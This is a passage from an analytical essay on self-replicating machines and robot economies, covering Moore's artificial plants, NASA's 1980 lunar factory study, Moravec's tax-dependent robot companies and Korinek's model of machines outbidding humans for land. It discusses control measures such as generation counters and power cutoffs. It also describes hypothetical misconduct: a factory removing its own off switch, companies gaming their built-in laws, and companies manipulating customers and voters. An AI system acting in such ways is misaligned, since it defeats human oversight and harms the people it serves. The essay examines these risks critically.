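Von Neumann wanted such changes because he hoped that machines could produce offspring able to do harder tasks than their parents. He showed that this was possible, but he did not study which variants would outcompete the others. His machines have the parts they need around them, and he left fuel and repair out of his theory. Selection would still occur if one variant copied itself faster than another, as with Lewontin's bacteria in plentiful broth. The automaton therefore provides a mechanism for heredity and variation, but we cannot infer from it whether its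 descendants would harm people, serve them or have anything to do with them.

### Moore's artificial plants

The mathematician Edward Moore thought nobody would build von Neumann's machine, because it had no use except as a demonstration. Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants*, proposed a self-replicating machine that would make money. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this the first known suggestion for a practical use of physical self-replicating machines.

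The first model would stand on a seashore. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon from the sand, and use sunlight to turn them into wires, gears, pipes and eventually another machine. Its owners would harvest it for its main material, such as magnesium, as farmers harvest cotton.

Moore admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler, but it makes products at a constant rate, whereas the plants would multiply. He thought they would be very successful if their number doubled every six months or year, and a poor investment if it doubled only as fast as money at compound interest. The plants would need no customer to order each copy, but investors would still judge the design by its returns.

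Moore also considered how to control the plants. They would need wheels or a propeller to avoid crowding together and blocking one another's sunlight, and designers might make them migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them. Governments would have to agree on areas for growing and harvesting. Moore called the ability to mutate "a doubtful benefit" and thought it safer, at least at first, for the plants to copy themselves exactly, because mutations might produce undesirable traits. Without heritable variation, the plants could not evolve, even if they multiplied by the million.

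### NASA's lunar factory

In September 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, gave a speech in San Francisco about putting 100 tons of self-copying machinery on the Moon. He said that after 20 years it might make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year. The following summer NASA brought 65 scientists, engineers and others to Santa Clara, California, for a ten-week study of automation in space. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders had decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial, but Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that they cover it. Four participants, including Freitas, then broke away to form their own team.

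Self-replicating machines were attractive because their number could keep doubling. A NASA working group had calculated the year before that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it made nothing else, but less than 20 years if it copied itself first.

The team designed a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would spend the first working year paving a site 120 meters across with melted lunar soil and unpacking the machinery. Mining robots would then dig soil for chemical plants to separate into useful elements. Other machines would shape these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Each year the seed would make 100 tons of its own components, enough to enlarge itself or build a second seed elsewhere. The one-year figure was a working assumption, and the team called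 its estimates for the components crude.

The hardest requirement was what the team called closure, the factory's ability to make all of its own parts. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable. Earth would send the remaining "vitamin parts," such as microelectronics and ball bearings. The team calculated that going from about 90% to 100% could mean processing ten to a thousand times as much soil, so importing the last few percent might be cheaper. Importing parts would also give people a simple means of control, since a factory that cannot make its own chips stops copying itself when the shipments stop.

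The team also proposed putting a counter in the factory's instructions to end copying after a set number of generations, and letting operators on Earth send a signal to cut the main power supply of one factory or all of them. It expected swarms of small machines to be harder to stop, and suggested controlling them with predator machines that dismantle other machines, or designing them to stop reproducing when crowded.

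The team was less confident about controlling intelligent factories. A machine that had to repair itself would have a lot of information about its own structure, and might find its off switch and remove it. The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to do this: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. It did not know whether those four would be enough.

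Unlike Moore, the team expected the machines to change. Factories in new places would need different equipment, so their programs would differ from their parents' and grow longer over time. The team warned that if one machine concentrated on reproduction "to the neglect of all other tasks we intend for it," its descendants might soon dominate. The share formula gives the same result for the B machines when nobody controls the copying.

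A machine that happened to repair its own kind and dismantle others would leave more descendants, though nobody had programmed it to prefer its relatives. Machines that faked the signs of kinship could then get repairs meant for relatives, and machines that detected the fakes would do better still. The team borrowed these arguments from the study of animal behavior and had no machines to test them on. It noted that the arguments might fit machines better than animals, because a machine's behavior comes from a program that can pass to its offspring. But engineers can also read and correct that program, which no one could do for an animal.

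The study warned that a system that copied itself freely on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy and smother them in waste, which was one reason to prefer the Moon. But it did not predict that machines would displace humans. It quoted a writer named Wesley, who declared in 1974 that machines would make carbon-based life extinct, and called this view "unduly pessimistic." The team wrote that humans might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate humans, or the two might live apart or combine.

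### Why doubling is not selection

If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory becomes 2 after one year, 1,024 after ten and 1,048,576 after 20. Moore gave 1,048,575 for 20 generations because he counted only the descendants. NASA's team gave 524,288 after 20 working years because the seed copies nothing during its first year. The factories would run out of room during the 32nd doubling, since about three billion seeds would cover the whole Moon.

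This growth involves no selection if the factories are all alike. Each has a fitness of 2, so the average fitness is also 2, and by the share formula their shares stay the same while the total number grows.

Moore's plants can illustrate what selection would add. Suppose there are 1,048,576 of them, and each year they double and their owners harvest half, so the number stays constant. Suppose also that one plant turns out to be different from the rest.

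| How one plant differs | Do its copies inherit the difference? | Does it affect survival? | Plants of this kind after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm breaks its propeller, so it misses every harvest | No | Yes | 1 |
| A copying error makes it blue | Yes | No | 1 on average |
| A copying error deletes its instruction to migrate to the harvest | Yes | Yes | 1,048,576 |

Only the third plant starts an evolutionary change. Its line doubles every year while the harvest keeps the number of other plants constant, so the two kinds are equally common after 20 years. Five years later, the third plant's line outnumbers the rest by 32 to 1. The harvest selects against the owners' interests, because they remove the plants they want and leave the others to breed. Darwin's Saxon sheep specialists did the opposite, breeding from the animals they wanted.

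Exact copying would prevent this, but the error rate would have to be extremely low. NASA's team estimated that a lunar factory's program would need at most about a trillion bits. Making a million copies would mean copying about 10¹⁸ bits, so even an error rate of one in 10¹⁸ would probably let a mistake through. Most mistakes would do nothing or break the machine, and comparing each copy with the original would catch nearly all of them. Moore's precaution is therefore realistic as long as the program is supposed to stay the same. It is much harder to apply to NASA's factories, because an inspector would have to tell a useful adaptation from the beginning of a line of factories that neglect their work.

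### The four questions

Of these works, only Eliot's dialogue predicts that machines will displace humans, and its narrator retracts the prediction. Lem's flies have driven out their cleverer rivals and, in Lauda's theory, the planet's land animals, but Lem does not suggest that the same must happen on Earth. Marshall and von Neumann supply mechanisms. Moore and NASA's team proposed useful machines and also warned about losing control of them.

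| | Who decides on copying? | Whose wants define success? | Who supplies the resources? | Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot's last machines | The machines | Nobody's | The machines find their own | Yes |
| Lem's flies | The flies | Nobody's | The sun and the planet | It has done so for millions of years |
| Von Neumann's automaton | Its controller | Nobody's, unless a designer adds a task | A ready supply of parts | Yes, while the parts last |
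| Moore's plants | Their program, within areas that governments allot | Those of the owners, as long as copying is exact | Sea, air, sand and sunlight | Yes |
| NASA's factory | Its program, until the counter runs out or Earth cuts the power | Those of its users on Earth | The Moon and the sun, perhaps with parts from Earth | Yes, if it makes all its own parts and nobody stops it |

Eliot's last machines and Lem's flies are under replicator-style selection. Moore's plants and NASA's factory would copy themselves without customers but still serve human purposes, though only while people kept working to ensure that they did. Butler's steam engines die out if people do nothing, whereas Moore's plants would multiply faster if people lost interest in magnesium and stopped harvesting.

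Even these machines would need someone to pay for the first one. The NASA study said that self-replicating systems "must make good economic sense or else" nobody would attempt them. Frosch left NASA when a new president took office in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle, the agency's new leaders chose not to fund the factory.

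## Hans Moravec's robot companies and their human customers

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that businesses and consumers would pay for the machines that eventually replaced humanity. NASA's factory, by contrast, had needed government funding, which the government declined to provide. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that advancing technology and economic competition made such machines inevitable. He welcomed them because he regarded robots as humanity's children. In the 1990s he also described how people might first live comfortably on Earth for a long time, supported by companies with no human workers.

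### Two contests in *Mind Children*

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) explains that humans pass on information through DNA and through culture, which is carried by example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA, but so far it has needed living people to keep it going. Moravec predicted that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

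Moravec called this a genetic takeover. According to the essay *Memetic Takeover*, the term comes from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that the first genes on Earth were clay crystals and that DNA later replaced them.

A takeover of this kind changes what carries information from one generation to the next, but that change alone does not kill anyone. Someone who loses a job may still live well on savings or a pension. As with George Eliot's self-reproducing machines, any harm to people would need a further explanation.

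*Mind Children* also relies on a contest between producers who automate and producers who don't. In *Robots That Rove*, an earlier essay, Moravec (1984) asked why any sane person would hurry toward machines that could replace people. He answered that societies compete, and that automated ones would be richer and better able to survive hard times. He argued that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon fall to the Soviet army or to the economic success of its trading partners. Its reasons for stopping would then have little influence in the world.

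This is the mechanism from the treatise in *Erewhon*, with countries added as competitors. Customers choose between automated and unautomated firms, but they do not decide wars between countries, so market selection covers only part of the argument.

The two contests can also end differently. Automated firms could drive every other firm out of business while humans still owned the winners, taxed them and lived off the proceeds. Competition between producers therefore explains why people would build machines that can do everything, but not why those machines would stop supporting people.

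Butler's mill owners could agree to scrap their engines together, but Moravec thought a worldwide agreement to give up progress would be worse than useless, because a virus, an asteroid or an exploding star would sooner or later wipe out humanity if it stopped advancing. That is a reason not to stop forever, but only a weak reason to hurry, since asteroids large enough to end humanity arrive millions of years apart.

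In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, Moravec made two remarks about choice that seem to conflict. "Progress is inflicted on people," he said, as natural evolution is. He also said that nobody would force robots on anyone, because "people will either buy their housecleaning robot or not buy it." Both remarks can be true of different people. A family can keep sweeping its own floor, but a cleaner whose employer buys a robot has no such choice, and the employer may have little choice either if rival firms have bought robots.

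### How people without jobs become customers

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec described what would happen on Earth once robots could do most work, a scenario he developed in his book *Robot* (1999). After the industrial revolution, he wrote, working hours gradually halved, which spread the remaining work among more people. Robots would displace labor so widely that the working day would have to shrink almost to zero. People might earn their living by amusing one another while robots grew food and made goods.

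Moravec saw a problem with human jobs such as singing, which depend on an audience with money. Much of that money begins as wages in farms and factories. As robots replace the last workers there, it stops flowing back to people, because "efficient, no-nonsense robots will not engage in frivolous consumption." Money accumulates in the automated industries, and prices fall both because goods cost less to make and because customers have less to spend. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme," robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

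The owners of a fully automated company still collect dividends, which they can spend on human services such as singing. Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs and shares in place of land. Most free people would live by serving the owners or one another. The problem is then how to distribute the income. Suppose the companies in an economy of 1,000 people make $50 million a year in profit and 50 people own them equally. Each owner receives $1 million, and the other 950 people live on whatever the owners choose to spend. If the government taxes the profit at 60% and divides the revenue equally among all 1,000 people, everyone gets $30,000, and each owner still has $430,000 in total.

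Moravec expected the majority to vote for something like this, and he discussed two ways of doing it. In the early 1980s James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could also use Social Security, its public pension system, which would probably need money from general taxes anyway once the baby boomers retired. The government could keep enlarging that subsidy with taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He liked the word "pension" for these payments because they would fund "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race."

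In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, which came several years before *Robot*, Moravec called redistribution the only answer "despite my free-market reflexes." He saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work could not match a machine's.

Stock is property, so its owners can keep it through a change of government, but they can also sell it and end up with nothing. People can't lose a pension that way, though voters have to defend it at every election. Stock also helps only if its owners can make the company pay out its profits. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article about *Robot*, Moravec imagined companies that superhuman machines would run and people would own "only nominally." Shareholders in such a company might struggle to enforce a dividend, which makes the tax more important.

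### Law, taxes and "choosy human customers"

In Moravec's account, law, taxes and consumer demand would shape the robot companies. The law already lets a company own property and sign contracts without giving it a right to exist. Courts can fine, restrict or dissolve a company, and could still do so if it had no human employees to imprison. By the middle of the twenty-first century, taxes would be a company's largest expense. Its income would come mostly from "choosy human customers." Basic goods would be too cheap to earn much, so most companies would have to keep inventing things to sell, such as robotic playmates, virtual worlds, new medical treatments and trips around the solar system.

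Suppose that ten companies each owe $100 million a year in tax. The government pays out the whole $1 billion in pensions, and pensioners spend all of it on the companies' products. A company that sells $130 million worth can pay its tax and has $30 million left for other costs, while one that sells $70 million worth fails. As a group, the companies only get back what they paid in tax, so they gain no money by having human customers. Each company needs customers because it owes the tax. In this scenario, buyers can select among companies only because voters can tax them.

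An ordinary tax on profits would not drive an unpopular company out of business, because a company that makes no profit owes nothing. Moravec's companies have to win customers to pay their taxes, which implies a tax they owe even in unprofitable years, such as one on land, energy or machinery.

Moravec distinguished two kinds of robot. Household robots would be consumer products, with looks and behavior designed to please the people who live with them. Robots that mine, manufacture and do research would be "molded by the constraints of the physical world rather than by human whim." He expected this second kind to become more varied than all living things.

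Customers still influence the worker machines, but only through prices. Someone buying a robot playmate can judge its voice and manners, but never sees the machine that dug the ore for its joints. If a digger uses half as much energy, the playmate becomes cheaper, and the digger's owner will order more like it. A digger that poisons a distant river may also make the playmate cheaper. Shoppers who compare only the playmates will reward both diggers, so lawmakers have to distinguish the efficient one from the polluting one.

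### Laws built into the companies

Moravec wanted to prevent companies from doing harm rather than rely on punishing them afterward. The Age of Robots divides a company's controlling software into two parts. Powerful reasoning programs devise possible plans and predict their results. Much simpler programs then score those results as good or bad, which determines what the company tries to do. Humans would write the law into the scoring programs. Moravec compared this to the three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people, but his version would be closer to the whole of company law, with weightings to settle conflicts between its provisions.

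He proposed several special clauses:

- Police clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue company, by refusing to serve it or by using force.
- Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make a company that grew too large split into competing parts.
- Other clauses would restrict what companies could sell, so that no customer could buy the means to do serious harm.

Moravec wrote that companies built this way would be "happy to die to ensure their legality." He saw little wrong with keeping even very intelligent machines in permanent service without a vote, because their designers could make them enjoy it.

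Moravec did not discuss the fact that the antitrust clause would make robot companies reproduce. Businesses don't ordinarily do so, as Rainey noted, but a robot company would whenever it grew too large and had to split. Its parts would presumably inherit its software. The companies would then meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and the traits that made a company grow would spread.

One such trait could be a convenient reading of the law. Moravec admitted that companies would sometimes find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws, and he expected a period of tuning to correct them. Suppose that 1% of companies interpret a safety rule in a way that saves money, and that this lets them multiply 10% faster each year than the rest. If nobody intervenes, they make up half of all companies after about 48 years. If inspectors shut down more than one in eleven of them each year, their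 share shrinks. Inspectors can therefore miss some offenders, but they have to recognize the offense and keep looking indefinitely, because new interpretations will keep appearing.

Identical laws in every company carry another risk. If the laws contain a mistake, every company has it, and none will count as a rogue for the others to suppress. Splitting large companies adds competitors, but they all have the same laws.

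### When companies learn to steer their customers

Customer choice is a safeguard only as long as companies respond to what people want without changing it. Moravec expected companies to change people's wants as well as respond to them. To win customers, they would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and use them to nudge people, "like adults redirecting toddlers." He did not think this required ill will, since the machines would just be doing their job, and he did not propose a built-in law against it.

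Market selection would encourage this. If spending $1 million on a better product brings in $1.2 million, and spending it on persuasion brings in $1.5 million, companies that persuade will outgrow companies that improve their products. The buyers who mistook the self-copying B machines for the more useful design could learn the truth and change their orders, but a customer whose tastes a company has altered may have no mistake to discover, because he really does prefer what he buys.

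Moravec described a gentle version of this to Platt, in which later household robots would explain to their owner, out of love, why he shouldn't do something he wants to do. Such advice might often be good, but the company that sells the robot also programs that love, and could use it to earn the money it needs to pay its taxes.

Competition might provide some protection, since people could pay for an adviser that detects manipulation by other companies. Moravec expected communities to diverge so much that some would live much as the Amish do today, and a trick that worked on one community might fail on another. But a buyer who can't tell when a playmate is manipulating him may not be able to tell when an adviser is, and the best-selling adviser may be the most reassuring one.

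Customers are also voters, and voters set the taxes that make the companies depend on customers. A company that can persuade people to buy a virtual world can probably persuade them that its taxes are too high. Law, taxes and demand all depend on people's judgment, so they are not three separate controls.

### What keeps the vote effective

Moravec thought that the main job of voters in the twenty-first century would be to make sure that robot industries kept supporting them. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage of *Robot* that explains why. Moravec argued there that robots in a completely free market would price humans out of existence, but that governments interfere with markets, above all by collecting taxes. Such interference could keep people in style "perhaps for a long while."

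Voters have usually had other kinds of power as well, because workers could strike and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. In Moravec's scenario people have no labor to withhold, and they spend money that the companies gave them. If a company refused to pay its taxes, the government would punish it, if necessary "by force purchased from other companies." Those companies would owe taxes too, and would enforce the law because they were programmed to, so the power of the vote would depend on the laws built into them.

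Platt pressed him on this. Robot companies would have every reason to look for loopholes, and the police and antitrust clauses were a second set of rules for companies that broke the first. When Platt said the system seemed fundamentally unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and he expected this to occupy the best minds of the century. Moravec was no more confident in his own synopsis of *Robot*, where he wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while," given "advance planning and diligent maintenance."

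Moravec's real-world models were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers did most of the labor and citizens shared the oil wealth. These countries show that people can be reasonably content when they don't have to work for a living. But in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, ruling families, not voters, decided how to share the money, so those two countries are evidence of rulers' generosity more than of voters' power. Moravec added that only poorer neighbors threatened the three countries' stability. Iraq had seized Kuwait in 1990, three years before his essay, and Kuwaitis got their country back because foreign armies fought for it.

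### When countries compete for robot companies

A factory without workers can operate almost anywhere. Moravec thought this would help poor countries, which could attract robot industries with land, raw materials and low taxes even if few of their people were trained. Communities that taxed too heavily would lose their companies and "learn modesty of expectation."

Other countries can undercut even a modest tax. Suppose two countries each host ten companies and tax each company $10 million a year, so each country collects $100 million. If one cuts its tax to $9 million and all the companies move there, it collects $180 million and the other gets nothing. The other can then attract all the companies by cutting its tax to $8 million. Each cut makes sense for the country that makes it, but the cuts can continue until the tax barely covers the cost of hosting the companies. Pensions would then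 shrink in both countries, even though every voter wanted to keep them.

Moravec partly foresaw this. He told Blair that "a little bit of human collusion" would be necessary, and suggested international rules, perhaps through the United Nations or the World Bank, requiring robot companies to pay taxes to the people of whatever country they settled in. A minimum tax in every country would stop countries from undercutting one another. But even one country outside the agreement could still attract many of the companies. They could also go to space, where Moravec expected them to move much of their research.

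A country could instead tax sales to its own residents, who are less likely to leave than factories. But this tax can't fund pensions for people who have no other income. If they spend $100 million in pensions and the tax rate is 40%, the government has $40 million for the next year's pensions and $16 million for the year after. It would do better to tax things that can't move, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Kuwait could live off its oil because the oil was in its own territory. A country with few valuable underground resources would have much less power over its robot companies, a difference missing from Moravec's comparison with the oil states.

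### Forecasts that can now be checked

Moravec gave dates for many of his predictions, including the following, none of which came true on time. In 1993 he predicted that general-purpose robots with roughly the abilities of a reptile would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that learned on the job to follow by 2020, and thought robotics might become the largest industry on Earth. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots as big as people would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage by 2010.

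In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) thought that the near-term predictions in *Mind Children* had held up well, except those about household robots. In 1988, several small companies were selling security, cleaning and transport robots, and he had hoped that these would lead to better ones. But human buyers did the selecting, and the early machines "did not attract customers, and the companies fizzled."

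Moravec then predicted small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and versatile robots by 2010. The vacuum cleaners arrived early. In 2003 he reported that the $200 Roomba seemed to be winning customers, and that Sony had sold hundreds of thousands of AIBO robot pets at more than $1,000 each. The versatile robots had not arrived by 2010.

Moravec repeatedly pushed back his date for human-level machines. In 1978 he thought that a crash program might take as little as ten years, in 1984 he estimated twenty years, and in both 1988 and 1998 he estimated forty. The last estimate, about 2040, has not yet been tested. These delays don't weaken his account of what would select robot companies, because it doesn't depend on when the robots arrive.

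Moravec told Platt in 1995 that unemployment in Europe was around 15% and would essentially never come down. The rate in the European Union was nearer 11%, and by 2019 it had fallen below 7%. The American retirement age has also risen, whereas his plan called for it to fall. When he wrote, people could draw a full Social Security pension at 65, but under a 1983 law anyone born in 1960 or later must wait until 67. Mass unemployment might change what voters demand, but so far an aging population has not led them to tax companies and retire younger.

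### The four questions

| | Household robots | Worker machines | Robot companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying? | The companies that make them | The companies that use them | The companies' own software, under laws that voters approve |
| Whose wants define success? | Those of customers, which companies may have shaped | Those of customers, through prices | Those of customers and voters |
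| Who supplies the resources? | The people who buy them | Their owners, from mines and power plants | Customers, largely with pensions that company taxes fund |
| Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? | No | Only if their owners found other customers | No, as long as they owe taxes that only human customers can help them pay |

On Earth, Moravec's robots are under market selection within legal limits. The last answer in the table depends on the tax, because a company that owed none would have to earn only enough for energy, materials and repairs, and could do so by selling to other robot companies.

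## Moravec's machines when humans are no longer the main customers

In Moravec's plan, a tax keeps robot companies dependent on human customers. He also described two ways machines could escape that dependence. On Earth, if governments didn't interfere, robot companies could trade with one another and drive prices beyond what people can pay. In space, part of a company could keep working without customers or taxes after the company itself had failed.

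### A completely free marketplace

In the passage of *Robot* that Joy quoted in 2000, Moravec wrote that robotic industries would "compete vigorously among themselves for matter, energy, and space." This would "incidentally" put the price of all three out of human reach, and people who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence." The robots in this passage displace people by bidding against one another, without attacking or robbing anyone.

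Joy called this "a textbook dystopia." He had been showing friends a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski argued that people would either drift into depending on machines until turning them off "would amount to suicide," or fall under an elite that controlled the machines and no longer needed anyone else. Joy was surprised to find support for this argument in Moravec's book, but Moravec describes a different mechanism, in which prices could ruin even people who had never let a machine make decisions for them.

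Moravec's problem also differs from the danger that worried Joy most, which was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines can copy themselves. Prices would rise just as much if factories built every robot to order, so banning self-copying machines would not solve the problem.

### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec began the passage with the general rule that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." As an example, he wrote that marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers, lived in South America until the isthmus of Panama connected it to North America. Northern placental mammals then eliminated almost all of them in "only a few thousand years."

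He was right that the northerners did well. According to *In the Wake of Invasion* (2014), more than half of the mammal genera in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North American genera have southern ancestors. But the exchange was far slower than he thought. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) puts the closing of the isthmus at around three million years ago and cites evidence that animals had crossed before then. A relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (2020) explains that later migrants came in pulses as ice ages raised and lowered the sea.

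The southern animals also died out at different times. *Metabolic skinflint or spendthrift* (2025) notes that several groups of large native plant-eaters were gone by the end of the Miocene, more than five million years ago. Others, such as the heavy-bodied *Toxodon* and the long-necked *Macrauchenia*, survived until roughly 12,000 years ago, almost three million years after the isthmus closed. These hoofed animals were placentals too, as were the giant ground sloths. Dozens of species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in South America.

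The sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials, are the best candidates for Moravec's story. Their extinction rate rose while northern carnivores were arriving, and biologists have long blamed competition. But *No evidence for niche competition* (2024) tested this explanation for the extinction of the South American saber-tooth and found no evidence to support it.

The late extinctions might fit Moravec's argument better. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) says that researchers blame human activity, climate change or both for the loss of *Toxodon* and the other giants, but that the evidence is inconclusive. If hunters were responsible, humans would be a better example of a superior competitor than any northern mammal.

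However, even a perfect fossil record would not establish what happens in a market, because a person who sells land is paid for it, while an animal that loses territory to a competitor gets nothing in return. Moravec's argument about prices therefore needs support other than the example of the mammals.

### Bidding for land

In an invented example, humans and machines spend all their income each year renting land, of which there are 100 units. "Machine income" means income that machines spend on their own needs, so it excludes profit that goes to human shareholders. The rent per unit is total income divided by 100.

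| | Human income | Machine income | Rent per unit | Land humans hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Machines earn more | 100 | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Same, with a 20% tax on machine income paid to humans | 280 | 720 | 10 | 28 |
| Machines earn far more | 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |
| Same, with the 20% tax | 2,080 | 7,920 | 100 | 20.8 |

When machine income rises from 100 to 900, humans lose four-fifths of their land, although they earn as much as before and nobody has stolen or copied anything. If they need 15 units of land to grow their food, they go hungry. Computers and clothes may have become almost free, but that doesn't help much if humans don't have enough land for food.

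The tax raises the human holding from 10 units to 28. Because it takes a fixed percentage, humans can always rent at least 20 units, however rich the machines become. A pension of a fixed amount would not protect them from rising rents, since a payment of 180 covers 18 units when the rent is 10 per unit but fewer than two when it is 100.

People who own land are safer than people who rent it, since in a completely free market nobody can make them sell. But some owners will sell because the price is high, and their children will have to rent at the new price.

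Machines can compete with humans for resources without a will to survive. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and AI as two species fighting over finite resources only if AI agents are "survival-driven"; otherwise, the agents compete on behalf of the people they serve. But a data center that only runs the work it is given still needs a site and electricity, and the more it earns, the more it can bid for them.

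### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek models this kind of rivalry in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019). Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in, but Korinek describes both in the same way. Humans and machines each supply labor and absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. Their numbers grow or shrink depending on how many resources they get. Their subsistence is the amount that just keeps their numbers constant, which includes food for humans and electricity and repairs for machines. In the model, land or energy is in fixed supply.

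Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version in which human and machine labor can replace each other:

output = land^α × (human productivity × humans + machine productivity × machines)^(1−α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to landowners in a competitive market. The rest goes to labor. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

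To see how the model works, suppose that α is one half, there are 100 units of land, and every human and every machine needs one unit of output a year. A human does one unit of work and a machine does six. Numbers then settle at these levels:

| | Humans | Machines | Output | What one human earns by working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines exist | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Humans own all the land | 180 | 120 | 300 | 0.17 |
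| Machines own all the land | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0.08 |

If humans own the land, they benefit from machines. The economy supports 180 people instead of 100, or if the population stays at 100, each person gets 1.67 units instead of one. But wages have fallen to a sixth of what a person needs, so the 180 people live mostly on rent, earning 150 units from land and 30 from work. If machines own the land, people die out because they have only their wages, which are too low to live on.

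The last row describes a working economy with no human customers. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs humans to buy its goods. He writes in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "An economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible." Two extreme cases that Moravec imagined, warehouses full of goods that nobody can buy and robots that outbid people for matter and energy, could therefore both happen, since robots would buy electricity but not singing lessons.

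Korinek concludes that as machines become ever more productive, the number of humans falls toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans keep everything beyond what the machines need for their own subsistence.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human goods.
3. Machines need something that only human labor can help produce.

Moravec assumed that robots would eventually do every job better than people, which makes the third condition unlikely. The second might hold for a while if machines moved to the asteroids. On Earth it fails as soon as a data center competes with a farmer for his field or the power for his pumps, which leaves ownership as the remaining condition.

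Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways machines could come to control more resources. Within the law, they could be more productive or more patient than people. A machine that reinvested a steady 5% return would own about 131 times as much after a century, while a family that spent the same return would own no more than at the start. Outside the market, machines could outwit people or use force, and Korinek mentions computer viruses as an example. His model therefore covers theft as well as trade, and its result doesn't depend on how machines acquired the land.

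His suggested policies include guaranteed subsistence incomes and property rights that only humans may hold. Farmland reserved for humans would protect people however high prices rose, but an income would protect them only if it rose with prices. Some legal scholars would instead let AIs control resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI agents, which would gain resources when the agents did well. Their purpose is to give the law something to hold responsible that can pay damages. But if these corporations could keep their profits indefinitely, they would be the patient owners that pose the danger in Korinek's model.

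The model's weakest part is its present-day evidence. In 2018 Korinek pointed to the rising price of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley, and to workers' falling share of income. He also counted investment, then about 18% of American output, as resources that machines absorb. But companies mostly bought those machines to make things for people. Investment would support his prediction only if the machines' output also went mainly to machines.

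### Why trade need not pay a living

One objection is that people should always have something to sell to machines, because of comparative advantage. This theory explains why a rich country gains from trade with a poor one even if it makes everything more efficiently. Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, raised this objection with Korinek, who agreed that both sides could gain but replied that it doesn't follow from the theory that people could live on the terms they got.

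Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or check 1,000 invoices, while a person can write five reports or check ten invoices. In the time it takes to write one report, the machine could check ten invoices and the person only two. Both gain if the person writes reports and the machine checks invoices. But the person's five reports save just three minutes of machine time. If an hour of machine time costs $1, nobody will pay the person more than five cents an hour.

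If machines were so scarce that an hour of machine time cost $400, the same person could earn up to $20. The objection is therefore a good one while machines are scarce. In Korinek's model they don't stay scarce, because their number grows until each one earns only its subsistence. Korinek gives the example of horses, which could still pull a plow after tractors arrived. Farmers stopped keeping them because the plowing was worth less than their feed.

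### Property and predation

Prices can starve people, just as wolves can starve foxes by eating the rabbits, but Miller and Drexler (1988) argue in *Comparative Ecology* that markets differ from ecosystems in property and consent. They wanted to design markets in which computer programs would buy and sell services, and compared such markets with ecosystems.

In nature an animal can take what it needs by force, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armor. Trees also waste effort by growing huge trunks to overtop their neighbors, although all of them would get the same sunlight if they stayed low. In Miller and Drexler's ideal market, nobody can take goods without the owner's consent, so the only way to get them is to offer something the owner would rather have. Unlike prey, which avoid predators, producers therefore look for customers. Miller and Drexler expected the winning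 strategy to be "productive and wary," which means selling honestly and buying carefully.

Human courts enforce property rights imperfectly, but a well-designed computer system can make theft between programs impossible. Fraud is harder to rule out, because the system would have to understand every promise a program makes.

By this standard, Moravec's free marketplace is not predation, since every sale of land has a willing seller. But consent only guarantees that the buyer and seller prefer the sale, which can still hurt a tenant who can no longer afford a field. Miller and Drexler could ignore such losses because their traders were programs, which are "not hurt when they go broke."

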